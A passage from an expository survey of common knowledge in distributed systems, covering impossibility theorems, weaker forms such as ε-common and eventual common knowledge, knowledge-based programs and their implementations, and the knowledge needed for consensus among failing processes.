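Every moment of a run is therefore two steps from the next, so a chain of these steps connects any moment to time 0. Since common knowledge is the same at both ends of such a chain, a group in this system can have common knowledge of a fact only if the fact was already common knowledge at time 0. This is the most general of the impossibility theorems because it applies even when every message arrives within a known time limit.

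Small uncertainties about when each processor starts and how long messages take are enough to produce temporal imprecision. Suppose messages take between 5 and 10 milliseconds. Q sends P a message at 100 milliseconds, P receives it at 107 and answers at once, and Q receives the answer at 114. Suppose instead that P and its clock had started one millisecond later, that the message had taken 8 milliseconds, and that the answer had taken 6. P would have received the message at 108, but its clock would have shown the same reading as before, and Q would still have received the answer at 114. Neither processor could have distinguished the two cases, even though P would have done everything a millisecond later in the second.

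Halpern and Moses conclude that, strictly speaking, neither practical networks nor people can gain common knowledge. The muddy children, for example, take slightly different and unpredictable times to understand their father's announcement, so it never quite becomes common knowledge.

The theorems allow some common knowledge. Whatever is true throughout a system, such as the protocol or a limit on delivery times, is common knowledge from the start. A global clock visible to everyone can also create new common knowledge. At five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock, even if no message arrives. This is consistent with the theorem about unreliable messages, because the clock shows the same time in the silent run. The theorem about temporal imprecision does not apply, because a global clock synchronizes the agents. An uncertainty of a few nanoseconds can also disappear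 in a model that measures time in minutes, and agents in such a model can gain common knowledge.

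## Weaker forms of common knowledge that real systems can reach

Databases complete transactions on several machines and people meet for lunch, which is hard to explain if joint action requires common knowledge and slight uncertainty about timing rules out any new common knowledge. Gonczarowski and Moses (2023) call this conflict the Halpern–Moses paradox in *Common Knowledge, Regained*. They point out that nothing new said in a video meeting is common knowledge when the meeting ends, because internet delays fluctuate.

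Fagin and colleagues argue that most tasks need less than perfect simultaneity, so a weaker state of knowledge is enough. They also point out that a model that measures time coarsely can leave out small delays, so agents can reach common knowledge within the model.

### Loosening "everyone knows"

Ordinary common knowledge is the greatest solution of X = E(φ ∧ X), where E means that everyone knows something now. Halpern and Moses keep the equation and replace E with a weaker operator:

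- **E^ε φ:** some interval of length ε contains the present moment, and each member knows φ at some moment within it.
- **E^◇ φ:** each member knows φ at some time during the run.
- **E^T φ:** each member knows φ when their own clock reads T.

The greatest solutions of the three new equations are ε-common knowledge (C^ε φ), eventual common knowledge (C^◇ φ) and timestamped common knowledge (C^T φ).

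| Notion | Coordination it supports | Channel that delivers it | S5 laws it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| C^ε | All act within ε of each other | A broadcast that reaches everyone within ε of each other | Truth, closure, negative introspection |
| C^◇ | If one acts, all act eventually | Messages that always arrive, with no time limit | Truth, closure, negative introspection |
| C^T | All act when their own clocks read T | Dated messages with a known maximum delay, and clocks that roughly agree | Truth |

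R2 and D2, whose messages arrive either at once or after exactly ε seconds, never gain common knowledge that R2 sent m, but they gain ε-common knowledge of it as soon as R2 sends m. Once R2 has sent m, R2 knows this, and D2 will know it within ε seconds. So "R2 has sent m" implies E^ε of the same statement at every point of the system. By the induction rule, which also holds for C^ε, it therefore implies C^ε of the same statement. If both processors act as soon as they know that R2 sent m, they act within ε seconds of each other. *Timely Coordination in a Multi-Agent System* (2012) notes that this is perfect coordination when ε is 0.

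If messages always arrive but may take any length of time, a broadcast still produces eventual common knowledge. Halpern and Moses prove that it cannot produce ε-common knowledge, however large ε is.

Suppose the two processors' clocks differ by at most two seconds and messages take at most three seconds to arrive. R2 sends a message at 12:00:00 by its own clock and includes that time. D2 must have the message by the time its own clock reads 12:00:05. The processors therefore have timestamped common knowledge, with timestamp T = 12:00:05, that R2 sent it. This would be ordinary common knowledge at T if their clocks agreed exactly, but since the clocks may differ by two seconds, it is only two-second common knowledge. In a protocol that works in phases, the phase number can serve as the clock, even if the machines do not finish each phase together.

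### The missing laws

A lamp in full view of a group goes out at noon, and we assume that everyone sees this at once. Half a second before noon, it is common knowledge that the lamp is lit, and half a second after, that it is dark. If ε is one second, a single interval of length ε covers both moments, so at noon the group has ε-common knowledge that the lamp is lit and ε-common knowledge that it is dark. These cannot both be true, so the truth axiom fails for ε-common knowledge.

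Closure also fails. While the lamp is dark, "if the lamp is lit, the door is open" is trivially true, so at noon the group also has ε-common knowledge of this conditional. But the door stays shut, so nobody ever knows that it is open. Closure does hold if each agent's knowledge is based on its complete history and the facts are stable, meaning that they stay true once they become true. "R2 has sent m" is stable, as are many of the facts that matter in a network.

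Negative introspection fails because an agent that has received no message may be unable to tell whether one was sent. If R2 has not sent m, the processors lack ε-common knowledge that it has, but D2 cannot tell that they lack it, since m might be on its way.

Timestamped common knowledge violates only the truth axiom, because it concerns what agents know when their clocks read T, which may not be the current time. For example, at eleven o'clock, people with accurate clocks already have timestamped common knowledge, for T = noon, that it is noon.

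### An endless exchange of acknowledgements

The equation and the infinite list of levels are equivalent for ordinary common knowledge but not for eventual common knowledge, as the two generals example shows. Suppose every messenger gets through and the generals acknowledge each other's messages forever. Let φ mean that A has sent the order to attack. Applying E^◇ k times to φ gives a formula that is true in every run where at least k messages arrive, so in the endless run it is true for every k.

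Eventual common knowledge of φ nevertheless fails in this run:

1. Suppose C^◇ φ were true. Then at some moment B would know it.
2. By that moment B has received only finitely many messages, so B considers possible a run in which only some finite number n ever arrive. C^◇ φ must be true in that run too.
3. In that run, the sender of the nth message never receives a reply, so this general can never tell the run from one where only n − 1 messages arrive. Since the sender knows C^◇ φ at some moment, it is also true in the run with n − 1 arrivals.
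4. Repeating step 3 leads to a run where no message arrives. There B never learns φ, so C^◇ φ is false.

Each level becomes known at some moment of the endless run, but neither general ever knows all of them at once. A general must decide at a particular moment whether to attack, which is why Halpern and Moses use the equation.

Halpern and Moses extend this argument to show that the generals cannot coordinate even an eventual attack. Suppose a protocol guarantees that if one general attacks, the other will eventually attack too. When a general attacks, it is then eventual common knowledge that at least one of them has attacked. But if messages may get lost, a fact can become eventual common knowledge in a run only if it also does so in a run with the same starting conditions and clock readings where no messages arrive. Nobody attacks in the run without messages, so nobody ever attacks.

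A lost message can, however, create these weaker states. Suppose R2 and D2 have synchronized clocks and send each other "OK" every second, each stopping as soon as an expected "OK" fails to arrive. If a message from R2 is lost, D2 notices and stops, and a second later R2 notices that D2 has stopped. They then have one-second common knowledge that a message failed to arrive on time. They could not have had this knowledge if every message had arrived on time.

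### Common knowledge between events

Gonczarowski and Moses change the definition of common knowledge by linking each agent's knowledge to an event that the agent can recognise. Suppose someone sends a note by a carrier pigeon that always arrives, after seven to eight hours. When the sender releases the pigeon, they know that the receiver will know the contents when it arrives. When it arrives, the receiver knows that the sender knew this at release, and so on without end. Gonczarowski and Moses count the contents as common knowledge between the sender at release and the receiver at arrival. They prove that sending a message creates this kind of common knowledge of its contents exactly when sending and receipt co-occur, meaning that in every possible history either both happen or neither does.

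In their version of the attack, two generals plan to attack at sundown and need at least an hour to prepare. Around noon, one of them learns that conditions are favourable and sends an emissary, who always arrives but takes between one and two hours. The generals have no accurate clocks and can recognise only sunrise, noon and sundown. They do not have ordinary common knowledge that conditions are favourable until sundown, when it is too late to prepare. But if one general starts preparing when he sends the emissary and the other when the emissary arrives, both are ready in time.

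This is consistent with the theorem that a joint attack requires common knowledge. Both generals can see the sun go down, so when they attack, it is common knowledge that they are attacking. The new definition describes what they need to know hours before the attack. The definition does not help if the emissary may get lost, because the message could then be sent without being received.

### Acting as if it were common knowledge

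People who solve the muddy children puzzle simply assume that the father's announcement becomes common knowledge. Halpern and Moses asked when such an assumption is safe. Suppose an observer ascribes beliefs to agents on the basis of their histories, and some of these beliefs are false in some runs. Halpern and Moses call the ascription internally knowledge consistent if the system contains a smaller set of runs, R′, such that:

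- in R′, all the ascribed beliefs are true;
- whatever history an agent has at a point of the full system, it has the same history at some point of R′.

No agent then ever observes anything that rules out the runs in which its beliefs are true.

For example, suppose that as soon as R2 sends a message m, it believes that m is common knowledge, and that D2 believes the same as soon as it receives m. If m takes ε seconds to arrive, R2 is wrong during that time. Let R′ contain the runs where m arrives instantly. In these runs, both beliefs are true because both processors' knowledge changes at the same moment. As long as the processors exchange nothing else, neither can ever tell that the actual run is not one of these.

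For the muddy children, R′ contains the runs in which they all understand their father at the same moment. In practice, Alice might take 0.2 seconds and Bob 0.3. If the father waits before asking his question, their answers do not reveal the difference, and the usual reasoning gives the right result. If he asks too soon, the reasoning may fail. Suppose only Bob is muddy, and he says "no" because he has not yet taken in the announcement. Alice, who is clean, would then wrongly conclude that she is muddy.

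Internal knowledge consistency ensures that agents never discover a mistake, but the mistake can still do harm. Several sites of a database usually record the same transaction at slightly different times. Until the last one does, their records contradict each other, and a program that relies on them may act wrongly. Gonczarowski and Moses also question how far economists can reason "as if" facts were common knowledge, since some economic models give very different results without that assumption.

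### What a small risk buys

Halpern and Moses mention that the generals can coordinate with high probability, but leave the details to the reader. If A sends n messengers at once and attacks whether or not any arrive, and each has an independent 0.1 probability of getting lost, then A attacks alone only if all of them are lost, which has probability 0.1^n. This is 10 per cent for one messenger, 0.1 per cent for three and one in a million for six.

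Waiting for an acknowledgement hardly helps. Suppose A sends three messengers, B attacks if the order arrives and sends three back, and A attacks only if one of those returns. B now attacks alone if the order arrives but the acknowledgement does not, which has probability 0.999 × 0.001 = 0.000999. The risk of a lone attack is almost the same as when A sends three messengers and attacks regardless, but it now falls on B. The probability of a joint attack drops from 99.9 to about 99.8 per cent. Sending all six messengers with the order would be much better.

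When A sends three messengers and attacks whether or not any get through, A is 99.9 per cent confident that B has the order. Once B receives it, B is certain that A will attack and knows how confident A is. They also hold all their further beliefs about each other with at least 99.9 per cent confidence, a state that game theorists call common p-belief.

These figures hold only if the losses are independent. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the enemy has closed the whole valley, no number of messengers can bring the risk below 1 per cent. If the enemy chooses which messengers to stop, the generals need something like the secret die in the protocol that Lehnherr and Rajsbaum studied.

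### Do people ever have common knowledge?

*Uncommon Knowledge* (Lederman 2017) argues from perception rather than timing. Roman and Columba are perfect reasoners on a game show, and this is public. They see a toy boat with a 100 cm mast, then another with a 300 cm mast. If the second mast is taller and both press a button, each wins $1,000. Anyone who presses alone, or when the second mast is not taller, loses $100. The players can see each other and the boat, so it seems as public as anything can be that the second mast is taller than 100 cm.

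The hosts have also publicly taught them some facts about eyesight:

- If the mast looks r cm tall to one player, then for all that player knows, it looks 3 per cent shorter to the other.
- If it looks r cm tall to a player, then for all that player knows, it is r cm tall.

Suppose the mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman. For all he knows, it may look 291 cm tall to Columba. If it did, then for all she knew, it might look about 282 cm tall to him. After 37 such steps, the height is 300 × 0.97^37, or about 97 cm. By the second fact about eyesight, the players therefore lack the 38th level of mutual knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm, so they lack common knowledge of it.

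The chain resembles the one for R2 and D2, with apparent heights in place of times. A margin smaller than 3 per cent would only make the chain longer. Unlike Williamson's argument about Mr Magoo, this one holds even if both players have perfect knowledge of their own mental states.

Lederman extends the argument to other facts by distorting several features at once. Roman could look greyer, squatter and lumpier to Columba at each step, until he looks like a rock. Rocks know nothing, so the players cannot have common knowledge of anything.

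The argument directly refutes the claim that whatever is public among perfect reasoners is common knowledge. As Lederman acknowledges, it does not prove that people never have common knowledge, because it assumes that the facts about eyesight are public too, and they rarely are. Lederman still thinks it makes this hypothesis worth exploring, and argues that coordination is not evidence against it. Roman can expect Columba to press the button because, in his experience, people usually do their part when everyone obviously benefits. This is compatible with the theorem about joint attacks, which covers only actions that are guaranteed to happen together, because Roman has no guarantee that Columba will press.

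Thomason regards this kind of objection as a form of scepticism, which needs a philosophical answer rather than a technical one. A modeller can treat common knowledge as an idealisation. If the players only press buttons, they observe nothing that contradicts the assumption that the mast looks exactly the same to both, so it is internally consistent to treat its height as common knowledge. This justifies the model, even though the players do not strictly have common knowledge.

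Defining common knowledge by an equation addresses a different worry, that nobody could hold infinitely many beliefs. Lederman does not share that worry, because for every number n above zero he knows that there are not exactly n unicorns. The equation also does not avoid the sailboat argument, because any state that satisfies it still implies the 38th level. Nagel (2024), in *Common knowledge and its limits*, abandons the levels. On her account, a group has common knowledge when signals such as eye contact unite its members in a single state of mind whose content must be true. Roman and Columba could then have common knowledge, but results that depend on the levels would need new proofs.

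The definition by Gonczarowski and Moses does not obviously help. For any threshold height, the mast may look just above it to one player and just below it to the other, so the two events do not co-occur.

One can also settle for an approximation of common knowledge. Lederman suggests that four levels of mutual knowledge might be enough to explain why Roman presses the button, and the sailboat argument does not rule them out. But he objects that the results showing the importance of common p-belief assume that the players are commonly certain of other things, such as the payoffs. A version of the sailboat argument casts doubt on common certainty as well.

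## Acting on knowledge: preconditions, message chains and knowledge-based programs

The theorem that a joint attack requires common knowledge follows from a simpler fact about a single agent, which Moses calls the knowledge of preconditions principle. If φ is a necessary condition for an agent's action, then the agent must also know φ to take that action.

Suppose a bank's cash machines are allowed to pay only customers with enough money in their accounts. Alice has enough, but today the machine cannot reach the bank, so it doesn't pay her. The bank's rule is about her balance, not what the machine knows. But if the machine paid her today, it would also pay a customer with an empty account, because it cannot tell the two apart without reaching the bank.

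The proof generalises this reasoning. To call φ a necessary condition for agent i's action α means that φ is true at every point of the system where i performs α. Suppose that i performs α at some point without knowing φ:

1. There is another point where i has the same local state and φ is false.
2. Agent i performs α there too, because its local state determines whether it does.
3. So i performs α at a point where φ is false, and φ was not a necessary condition after all.

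Step 2 assumes what Moses calls a conscious action: for any given local state, the agent performs the action either at every point where it has that state or at none. All of an agent's actions are conscious if it follows a deterministic protocol and can move at every step. If the machine tossed a coin to decide whether to pay, "the machine is paying" would trivially be a necessary condition for paying, but the machine's local state before the toss would not determine whether this condition held. The assumption also fails in asynchronous systems, where agents and messages may take any length of time, because an agent's local state does not determine when it acts. Moses notes that variants of the theorem cover both cases.

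A conscious action requires no awareness, despite its name. Moses applies the principle to a jellyfish that never stings itself, whose stinging cells must somehow register that what they touch is not the jellyfish. He also applies it to a legal system that jails only the guilty, where the judge must know that the accused is guilty. The principle covers only conditions that hold without exception. Real courts sometimes jail innocent people, so guilt is not strictly a necessary condition for jailing someone, and the principle does not imply that their judges know who is guilty.

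An engineer applying the principle has to ensure that the system gets the necessary information to the agent and that the agent detects that it has this information.

### Acting together and acting in turn

In the firing squad problem, several agents must fire at the same moment, and only after at least one of them has received a "go" message from outside. Let ψ mean that at least one agent has received this message.

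1. ψ is a necessary condition for each agent to fire, so by the principle an agent i that fires knows ψ.
2. Another agent j fires only if i fires at the same moment. So K_i ψ is a necessary condition for j to fire.
3. By the principle, K_j K_i ψ is then a necessary condition for j to fire as well, and so for everyone.
4. Repeating these steps produces every chain of Ks, of any length and in any order. Together these chains amount to common knowledge of ψ.

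The theorem about the generals showed that agents who act together have common knowledge that they are acting. Moses's version adds common knowledge of every condition on which the action depends. It also yields a rule for the agents, which is to fire as soon as ψ becomes common knowledge. Agents who follow this rule fire together, because ψ becomes common knowledge for all of them at the same time. No correct protocol that exchanges the same messages can make them fire sooner.

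Actions that must follow a fixed order require less knowledge. Suppose a bank confirms an order only if the customer has paid, a warehouse packs the goods only after the bank has confirmed, and a courier sets out only after the warehouse has packed. Let ψ now mean that the customer has paid.

- When the bank confirms, it knows ψ.
- When the warehouse packs, it knows that the bank has confirmed, and therefore that the bank knows ψ.
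- When the courier sets out, it knows that the warehouse has packed, and therefore that the warehouse knows that the bank knows ψ.

In symbols, the courier needs K_courier K_warehouse K_bank ψ, which logicians call nested knowledge. The argument requires that ψ stay true once it is true and that each agent remember that it has acted. If the bank erased its records after confirming, the warehouse could know that the bank once knew about the payment, but not that it still does. Remembering a single action takes only one extra bit of memory, so requiring it is a much weaker assumption than perfect recall.

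The order can also include delays. Suppose Alice may act only if Bob acted at least five steps earlier, and ψ is a necessary condition for Bob's action. Then when Alice acts, she must know that Bob knew ψ at least five steps earlier.

Nested knowledge can be sufficient as well as necessary for acting in the right order. If each agent acts as soon as it has the nested knowledge it needs, the actions occur in order and as early as the messages allow. This works only if no agent delays. If the warehouse learns of the confirmation but puts off packing, a courier who relies on what the warehouse knows will set out too early.

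### How messages and silence carry knowledge

In 1978 Leslie Lamport argued, by analogy with light in the theory of relativity, that one event in an asynchronous system can influence another no faster than messages travel. One event "happened before" another if the same agent took part in both and the first came earlier, if the first was the sending of a message and the second its receipt, or if a chain of such steps leads from the first to the second. Ben-Zvi (2011), in *Causality, Knowledge and Coordination in Distributed Systems*, a doctoral thesis that Moses supervised, points out that this relation identifies only possible causes, since the second event might have occurred anyway.

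K. Mani Chandy and Jayadev Misra connected Lamport's relation with knowledge in 1986. Suppose a variable in the bank's memory does not show a payment at time t, but at a later time t′ the warehouse knows that it does. Chandy and Misra proved that a chain of messages must have led from the bank to the warehouse between t and t′. Without such a chain, there could be another run in which the bank and everything its later steps would have influenced pause at t. The warehouse would notice no difference by t′, but the variable would still not show a payment.

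Nested knowledge requires a message chain that passes through the agents in order. For the courier to know that the warehouse knows that the bank knows of the payment, a chain must run from the bank to the warehouse and then to the courier, perhaps with other agents in between. The bank cannot achieve this just by notifying both of them directly, because the courier cannot tell whether the bank's message to the warehouse has arrived.

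Ben-Zvi studied systems with a shared clock and a known limit on how long each message can take. In these systems agents can also learn from not receiving a message, as agent 1 did in Computing the Max. Suppose Alice watches the water level behind a dam. At every clock tick when the level is high, she sends Bob a dated warning, which arrives within two ticks. At tick 5 the level is normal, so she sends nothing.

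At tick 6, Bob still doesn't know what the level was at tick 5, since a warning might be on its way. At tick 7 any warning would have arrived, so he knows that the level was normal. Alice can work this out too, and at tick 7 it is common knowledge between them that the level was normal at tick 5, even though no chain of messages has passed from Alice to Bob.

Like agent 1, Bob could learn nothing from the silence if he had no clock. The same would be true if warnings could get lost or take any length of time to arrive, or if Alice sometimes forgot to send them.

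Time limits can also replace part of a message chain. Suppose the bank learns of a payment at tick 0 and immediately sends dated notices to the warehouse and the courier. The warehouse's notice takes at most three ticks and the courier's at most ten, but this time the courier's arrives after one. At tick 3 the courier knows that the warehouse knows of the payment, although the warehouse has sent it nothing. The warehouse does not yet know whether the courier's notice has arrived.

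Ben-Zvi and Moses call the pattern behind such knowledge a centipede. Its body is a chain of influence from the original event to the last agent, here from the bank to the courier. Each agent in between has a leg, which means that enough time has passed to guarantee that a message sent from some point on the body has reached that agent. Here the warehouse's leg starts at the bank. They proved that agents in systems of this kind can gain nested knowledge of a spontaneous event, such as the arrival of a payment, only if there is a centipede. Common knowledge requires a stricter pattern, the centibroom, in which the legs to all members of the group start from the same point. In the example, that pattern is complete at tick 10, when both notices must have arrived.

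### Programs with tests for knowledge

If agents must know certain facts before they act, a designer might write those conditions directly into the program. A knowledge-based program, as Fagin and colleagues define it, is a list of instructions of the form "if this test succeeds, do that", where a test may refer to the agent's local state and to what the agent knows. A muddy child's program has two instructions: "if you have heard the question and know whether you are muddy, say 'yes'" and "if you have heard the question and do not know, say 'no'".

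No computer can run such a program as it stands. Whether an agent knows something depends on all the runs of the system, which depend on what the agents do, which depends on the results of the tests. *Epistemic Model Checking for Knowledge-Based Program Implementation* (2010) explains the usual way out of this circle, which is to treat the program as a specification that an ordinary protocol may or may not satisfy. To find out whether a protocol P implements it:

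1. Generate the system that consists of all the runs of P in the given context.
2. Evaluate the knowledge tests in that system, for every local state that occurs in it.
3. Compare the actions that the tests prescribe with the actions that P prescribes. If they always agree, P implements the program.

Consider again the sender S and receiver R with one bit and a line that may lose messages. S wants R to know the bit, and R wants S to know that it does. Writing K_R(bit) for "R knows whether the bit is 0 or 1", the program is:

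- S: if ¬K_S K_R(bit), send the bit.
- R: if K_R(bit) ∧ ¬K_R K_S K_R(bit), send an acknowledgement.

The protocol described earlier, in which S repeats the bit until an acknowledgement arrives and R acknowledges forever, is an obvious candidate. In the system that it generates, the tests give these results when the bit is 0:

| Agent and local state | Result of the test | Action |
|---|---|---|
| S: 0 | R may not have the bit, so S does not know that R knows it | Send the bit |
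| S: 0, ack | R must have the bit, so S knows that R knows it | Stop |
| R: blank | R does not know the bit | Do nothing |
| R: 0 | R knows the bit, but every acknowledgement may have been lost | Send an acknowledgement |

The candidate protocol prescribes these actions, so it implements the program. If the line eventually delivers any message that an agent keeps sending, R learns the bit and S can stop.

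In other contexts, the same program leads to different protocols. If every message arrives in the round it is sent and S remembers having sent the bit, S sends it once and R never acknowledges it. If only the acknowledgements are that reliable, R sends just one. If the bit is common knowledge from the start, neither agent sends anything. The ordinary protocol would go on sending messages in all these contexts.

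A designer can also prove facts about a knowledge-based program without knowing how the agents will get their information. Huang and van der Meyden (2016), in *The complexity of approximations for epistemic synthesis (extended abstract)*, describe a robot that moves along a track until it knows that it has reached at least position 2, and then halts. Because an agent can know only what is true, the robot never halts too early, whatever sensor it has. Whether it ever halts depends on the sensor, and a blind robot would keep going.

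### Programs with no implementation, or several

To reduce the number of messages, S could be instructed to send the bit unless it knows that R will eventually know it. No protocol implements this instruction if the line delivers every message. If S sends the bit in some local state, the message is certain to arrive, so S knows that R will eventually know the bit and should not have sent it. But if S never sends anything, R never learns the bit, so the instruction required S to send it.

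*Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* avoids the problem by having S consider what would happen if it did not send the bit now. If R would learn the bit anyway, S does nothing. Many protocols then satisfy the program. For example, S may send the bit at a fixed time k if it is 0, or at a fixed time m if it is 1, and send nothing else. S can wait until then because it will send the bit later.

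Fagin and colleagues reduce the difficulty to a single agent and a variable x, which starts at 0. The agent's local state is the value of x, so it has no clock. It cannot wait a few rounds and then set x to 1 for the first time, because its local state until then is the same as at the start, and it would have acted at once. This leaves two possible runs, one in which x stays 0 and one in which the agent sets x to 1 in the first round. A system can contain either or both:

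| Runs in the system | "If you know x will be set to 1, set it to 1" | "If you know x will never be set to 1, set it to 1" |
|---|---|---|
| x stays 0 | The agent does nothing, which fits | The agent sets x to 1, which does not fit |
| The agent sets x to 1 | The agent sets x to 1, which fits | The agent does nothing, which does not fit |
| Both runs | The agent does nothing, so the second run cannot occur | The agent does nothing, so the second run cannot occur |

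The first program requires the agent to act at once if it knows that it is going to act. It has two implementations, because an agent that acts at once and an agent that never acts both comply. The second program has none. Fagin and colleagues do not regard either result as a defect, because specifications in general can be loose or impossible to satisfy.

Both programs refer to the future, but a program can have several implementations without doing so. In another of their examples, a robot starts at position 0 and must stop at position 2, 3 or 4. In each round the environment either moves it one step forward or leaves it where it is. Its local state is the current reading of a sensor that may be wrong by one. The program says: if you know that you are at 2, 3 or 4, halt. Two ordinary programs implement it:

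- **Halt if the reading is 3.** A reading of 3 guarantees that the robot is at 2, 3 or 4. A reading of 4 does not, because a robot that happened never to read 3 may already be at 5. Such a robot can pass through the whole region without stopping.
- **Halt if the reading is 3, 4 or 5.** The robot can never get past position 4, because every possible reading there makes it halt. So a reading of 4 means that it is at 3 or 4, and a reading of 5 means that it is at 4. If the environment keeps moving it forward, it always stops in the right region.

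In the second case, the robot can trust a reading of 5 only because it always halts when it gets one. A designer who checks only that the robot never halts in the wrong place would accept either program, although only the second ensures that it halts in the right place.

The first implementation no longer works if the robot has a clock. At tick 3 the robot has moved at most three steps, so if the sensor then reads 4, the robot knows that it is at position 3 and has to halt, but the first implementation would let it continue.

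### When there is exactly one

Fagin and colleagues prove that a knowledge-based program has exactly one implementation, as far as the agents' behaviour is concerned, if three conditions hold:

- The tests contain no operators for time.
- The context provides witnesses: whenever an agent does not know φ, there is a point no later than the present that it cannot distinguish from the actual one and where φ is false.
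- The context does not exclude any history that the agents' actions can begin, so every such history continues into some complete run.

One can then construct the system round by round. The starting states determine the results of the first tests, and those results determine the first actions. The actions determine which histories are possible up to time 1, the next tests use those histories, and so on. Witnesses ensure that nothing added later can change the result of a test.

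If every agent knows the time, there are always witnesses, because an agent can confuse the present only with other points at the same time. The robot without a clock lacks them. At tick 3, at position 3 and with a reading of 4, it does not know that it is in the region. The point that could show this has the robot at position 5, which it cannot reach before tick 5.

S and R have no clock either, but the bit-transmission program has witnesses. Until S receives an acknowledgement, it cannot rule out that the system is still at its starting point, where R does not have the bit. Once R has the bit, it cannot rule out that it has only just received it, before any acknowledgement could have reached S. The protocol derived above is therefore the program's only implementation.

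The muddy children all know which round it is, so their program has a single implementation too. A child who sees k muddy foreheads says "no" to the first k questions and "yes" from then on. *Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics* (2013) automates the round-by-round construction. The resulting behaviour is the same whether the children remember everything or know only the time, each other's foreheads and the latest answers.

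If it is common knowledge from the start that every child is muddy, the same knowledge-based program makes them all say "yes" to the first question. Ruling out other starting states has changed what the children do in a state that was already possible. With an ordinary program, ruling out starting states only removes runs. Halpern (2000), in *A note on knowledge-based programs and specifications*, argues that this difference is a feature of knowledge-based programs rather than a problem. However, a designer who learns more about the context has to derive the ordinary program again.

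The three conditions are sufficient for a unique implementation but not necessary. Knapp, Mühlberger and Reus (2023), in *Interpreting Knowledge-based Programs (Extended Version with Proofs)*, discuss an agent that has no clock and cannot see the variable x, which starts at 0. In one program, the agent may set x to 3 if it knows that x is not 1, and to 1 if it knows that x is not 3. This program has two implementations, because either value can occur as long as the other never does.

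In a second program, the agent may set x to 1 whatever it knows, to 3 if it knows that x is not 1, and to 2 if it knows that x is not 3. Because x can be 1, the agent does not know that x is not 1, so it never sets x to 3. It therefore knows that x is not 3 and may set x to 2. This is the only implementation, although at the start the agent lacks a witness for its ignorance of whether x is 1. Knapp and colleagues turn this kind of reasoning into an algorithm that tracks which states must be reachable and which cannot be reached. The algorithm solves the second program completely but does not determine whether x can be 1 or 3 in the first.

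### How hard it is to find an implementation

Fagin, Halpern, Moses and colleagues (1997), in *Knowledge-based programs*, determined how hard it is to decide whether a program has any implementation, or exactly one, in a context with finitely many states. According to Huang and van der Meyden, deciding whether an implementation exists is PSPACE-complete if the program's tests may use operators such as ◇, which describe a single run, and NP-complete if they use CTL, a language that describes the different ways a run may continue. The problem is NP-hard even for one fixed, simple program.

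If the tests do not mention time and the agents know what time it is, there is always exactly one implementation, but with perfect recall it may need unlimited memory. *Symbolic Synthesis* reports that no algorithm can decide in general whether a finite-state machine would be enough. For a single agent with perfect recall, *Synthesis from Knowledge-Based Specifications* (2013) gives a method for constructing an implementation whenever one exists.

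A designer can guess an ordinary condition for each knowledge test and have a computer check whether the two are equivalent in the resulting system. *Epistemic Model Checking* does this for protocols that broadcast messages anonymously. When agents have perfect recall, the check is possible for programs that end after a fixed number of steps, but no algorithm can carry it out for all programs that run forever.

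Huang and van der Meyden weaken the specification to make the task easier. They require only that an agent has the relevant knowledge whenever its ordinary test succeeds, so the test may sometimes fail even when the agent has the knowledge. An implementation then always exists, but it may be useless, as with a cash machine that never pays anyone. They therefore choose the tests one at a time. After each choice, they improve their estimate of what the agents will know and use it to choose the next test. They identify two ways of making these estimates that come closest to the program's original meaning while keeping the computing time polynomial in the size of the system.

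## Agreement among agents that may fail

The generals cannot coordinate because their messengers may not arrive. In a real network the machines themselves may also fail. The standard problem here is consensus, also known as Byzantine agreement. Each of n agents starts with a value, 0 or 1, and at most t of the agents are faulty. A protocol must ensure that:

- every working agent eventually decides on a value and never changes it;
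- all working agents decide on the same value;
- at least one agent started with that value.

Without the last condition, the agents could always decide 0. Simultaneous agreement also requires the working agents to decide in the same round, while eventual agreement lets them decide in different rounds.

How hard the problem is depends on what faulty agents can do:

- **Crash:** the agent follows its protocol until some round, sends only some of its messages in that round, and sends nothing afterwards.
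- **Sending omission:** the agent may fail to send any of its messages at any time, but otherwise follows its protocol.
- **Byzantine failure:** the agent may do anything, including lie and tell different agents different things.

For crashes and omissions, we assume that all agents know the round number and that every message arrives in the round it is sent. A missing message then proves that something has failed.

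### Knowledge among the working agents

A crashed agent learns nothing more, so nothing new can become common knowledge among all n agents. The group operators must therefore refer to the working agents, a group whose membership varies from point to point. In *Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Moses (1986) defines Eφ to mean that every agent that has not crashed knows φ, and builds common knowledge from E in the usual way. He did this work on crashes with Cynthia Dwork.

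Negative introspection can fail for distributed knowledge because the agents may not know exactly who belongs to the group. Suppose that in round 1 Anna sends her value only to Bob and then crashes. Bob sends all his own messages for that round and then crashes too. The remaining agents cannot work out Anna's value, even by pooling their information. But for all they can tell, Bob is still working, in which case the working agents would have distributed knowledge of the value. So the remaining agents lack distributed knowledge of it, but even together they do not know that they lack it.

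When agents can omit messages, an agent may not even know whether it is faulty itself. Researchers therefore use a form of belief that depends on the agent's own correctness. Writing N for the set of working agents, they define

B_i φ = K_i (i ∈ N → φ).

An agent believes a fact, in the sense used here, when it knows that the fact is true if the agent itself is working. For example, Anna believes that her last message reached everyone because she knows that it did if she is working. A working agent's beliefs of this kind are always true, but a faulty agent's may be false. Common belief in φ is the greatest solution of X = EB(φ ∧ X), where EB(ψ) means that every working agent believes ψ.

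### Deciding at the same moment

Simultaneous agreement is a joint action, so the argument about the generals applies. When the working agents decide on a value v, it is common knowledge among them that they are deciding on v, and therefore that some agent started with v.

Dwork and Moses showed that this common knowledge is also sufficient. The agents decide 0 as soon as it is common knowledge that someone started with 0. If they have common knowledge only that someone started with 1, they decide 1. They decide together because common knowledge begins at the same moment for all of them.

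The remaining question is when an initial value becomes common knowledge. Assume that in every round each agent sends everything it has observed so far. Even then, a single possible crash prevents a decision after one round. Suppose Anna, Bob and Carol all start with 1 and nobody crashes. The chain below gives Anna's initial value and says which of her messages arrive:

1, both –Bob– 1, only Bob's –Carol– 1, neither –Bob– 0, neither –Carol– 0, only Bob's –Bob– 0, both

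Similar chains change Bob's value and then Carol's. The run where everyone starts with 1 is therefore connected to the run where everyone starts with 0, so it is not common knowledge that anyone started with 1.

If up to t agents can crash, such chains can last for t rounds, so agreement takes t + 1 rounds in the worst case. Researchers already knew this bound. Moses shows that agents can sometimes agree sooner, which many researchers had thought the bound ruled out.

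A clean round is one in which no agent crashes. Afterwards all working agents have the same information about the initial values, so they can decide once it is common knowledge that a clean round has occurred. An adversary who wants to delay the decision has to crash one agent in every round. If more than one agent per round crashes early on, the adversary has wasted some of its crashes.

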